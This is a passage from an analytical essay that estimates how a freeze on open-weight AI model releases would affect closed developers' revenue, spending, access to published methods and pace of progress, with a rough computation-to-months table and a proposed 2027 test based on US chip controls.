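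Capital spending also reached a record. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Wing's *Kimi*, an analysis by a venture capital firm, uses the same total and describes K3 as good news for companies that sell computing. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) makes a similar point about Nvidia, because running K3 at full strength takes a large cluster of its chips. Some of the new data centres may therefore run open models, which weakens the record spending as evidence of investment in frontier training.

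These figures are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that open models near the frontier stop investment in closed ones. They don't refute the weaker claim that open models slow that investment, because it might have grown even faster without open competition. Neither Stout nor Lambert estimates the size of that effect.

### How much money would a freeze bring in?

Nagle and Yue's upper estimate is that open models saved their users $1.23 billion in 2025. Closed models were about six times as expensive, so without open models those users would have paid closed developers roughly $1.5 billion in total, or about 4 per cent of that year's market.

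A release freeze would bring closed developers less than the $1.5 billion at first, because hosts could keep selling Kimi K3.1 Pro and the other old models. The amount would grow as more customers needed better models. Closed developers could also charge their existing customers more once new open models stopped matching theirs, and the $1.5 billion doesn't include that extra revenue.

Under a freeze, shortages of computing power at open-weight developers would send some extra customers to the closed laboratories. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. If a freeze prevented other companies from hosting Moonshot's next model, some of the customers Moonshot couldn't serve would probably buy Claude or GPT instead.

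Even without a freeze, some of the price pressure would be weaker than it looks. K3's licence requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, and most of the first seven hosts on OpenRouter charged the same price for input, according to a July post by Willison (2026).

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in July that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models "would protect US AI companies from competition", though he opposed such a ban (Anthropic). A freeze on new releases would also protect closed developers from competition, but to a lesser extent.

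### What closed developers take from open work

Closed developers have used open work, but they publish too little to show how much they depend on it. For example, OpenAI says that gpt-oss, its own open-weight model, handles long texts with YaRN, a method that independent researchers published in 2023 along with modified Llama weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether its closed models also use YaRN.

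Meta may have built on open weights more directly. Bloomberg reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Meta was training a model code-named Avocado partly by distilling Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, was closed at launch. Any claim that the strongest closed models, such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra, rely on other companies' open weights is speculation. Their developers have little reason to start from a weaker model, though they could use open models for experiments.

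Published methods probably matter more to closed laboratories than open weights do. Lambert traces the spread of Gated DeltaNet, a method introduced in late 2024 that lets a model process long texts with less computing. AI2 then used it in an Olmo model, Alibaba switched to a related design for Qwen, and Moonshot developed its own version for K3. The method went from the original paper to a frontier-scale model in about a year and a half, and Lambert credits academics with much of the progress. All the models he names have open versions, so the example shows how quickly a published method can spread, but not that closed laboratories adopted this one.

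Outside findings can also reach closed laboratories through joint work. Anthropic and AE Studio, for example, worked together on training methods that could make open-weight models safer. A freeze would hurt recruitment more slowly, because students could still learn on old weights. It might take years before new graduates knew noticeably less about current models.

### Weights alone, or papers too?

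Under a freeze on weights, closed developers could still read about new methods. Moonshot described its version of Gated DeltaNet in a paper, so a competitor could try it without K3's weights. Without the weights, though, it would be harder to tell whether the method worked as well as Moonshot said. Papers might also become rarer, even if still legal. Chinese laboratories originally released models to win users, attention and feedback, and a paper about a model that nobody can download brings less of all three.

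The rough calculation below assumes, as in the earlier projection, that a year of frontier progress equals a tenfold increase in training computation, with better methods counted as extra computation. Multiplying a laboratory's effective computation by m then moves it forward by 12 × log₁₀(m) months. The first two rows use Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, when it spent $8.95 billion on computing, and assume that it spends all the extra revenue on more computing.

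| Change | Effective computation | Shift in the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| revenue rises by 10 per cent | × 1.18 | 0.9 months earlier |
| revenue rises by 50 per cent | × 1.91 | 3.4 months earlier |
| the laboratory misses a method worth 1.2 times as much computation | ÷ 1.2 | 1 month later |
| the laboratory misses methods worth 2.5 times as much computation | ÷ 2.5 | 4.8 months later |

The last row uses the efficiency gain that Moonshot claims for K3 over K2. It is close to a worst case, because a leading closed laboratory has surely found many of the same improvements. The estimate in the 10 per cent row could be too low. If half of Anthropic's computing serves customers and all the extra money went into training, the shift would be 1.6 months. The estimate could also be too high in the short run, since Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and so could already afford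 to spend more.

A laboratory with a steady 10 per cent more revenue would stay about a month ahead of where it would otherwise be, but one that missed a useful outside method every year would fall a little further behind each year unless it discovered the methods itself. A freeze on weights alone therefore seems slightly more likely to speed closed laboratories up than to slow them down. If governments ended publication altogether for several years, a slowdown would become more likely.

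### Would closed laboratories relax?

Less competition could also reduce the pressure on closed developers to move quickly, but open models create only a small part of that pressure. In its prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic presents self-improving AI as the core of its plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Its closest rivals are closed developers, which would keep competing during any release freeze. Chinese laboratories would too, by selling their new models through APIs.

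People also disagree about whether a slower frontier would be bad. In September, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), Ball called for an end to the AI "race", arguing that experts can't, or soon won't be able to, guarantee that frontier systems will behave safely. If the aim is to slow the frontier, his July argument becomes a reason to keep publishing weights. Lambert already takes this view, and thinks cheaper models and slightly slower progress would give society more time to deal with new abilities.

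### A possible test in 2027

American chip controls may soon provide some of the missing evidence without a freeze. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president said the new rules will slow the training of the company's models and delay updates, and that the outlook is worse for smaller companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. If strong open releases become rarer in 2027, economists could check whether closed developers raise prices or spend more on research. The best comparison would be between tasks where open models had nearly caught up and tasks where they were still far behind, since a lack of new open models should affect prices more in the first group.

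Even then, the effect of competition would be hard to isolate. The Institute for Progress estimates that chips rented abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's AI computing. If the owners rent those chips to American laboratories instead, closed models could improve faster simply because their developers have more chips.
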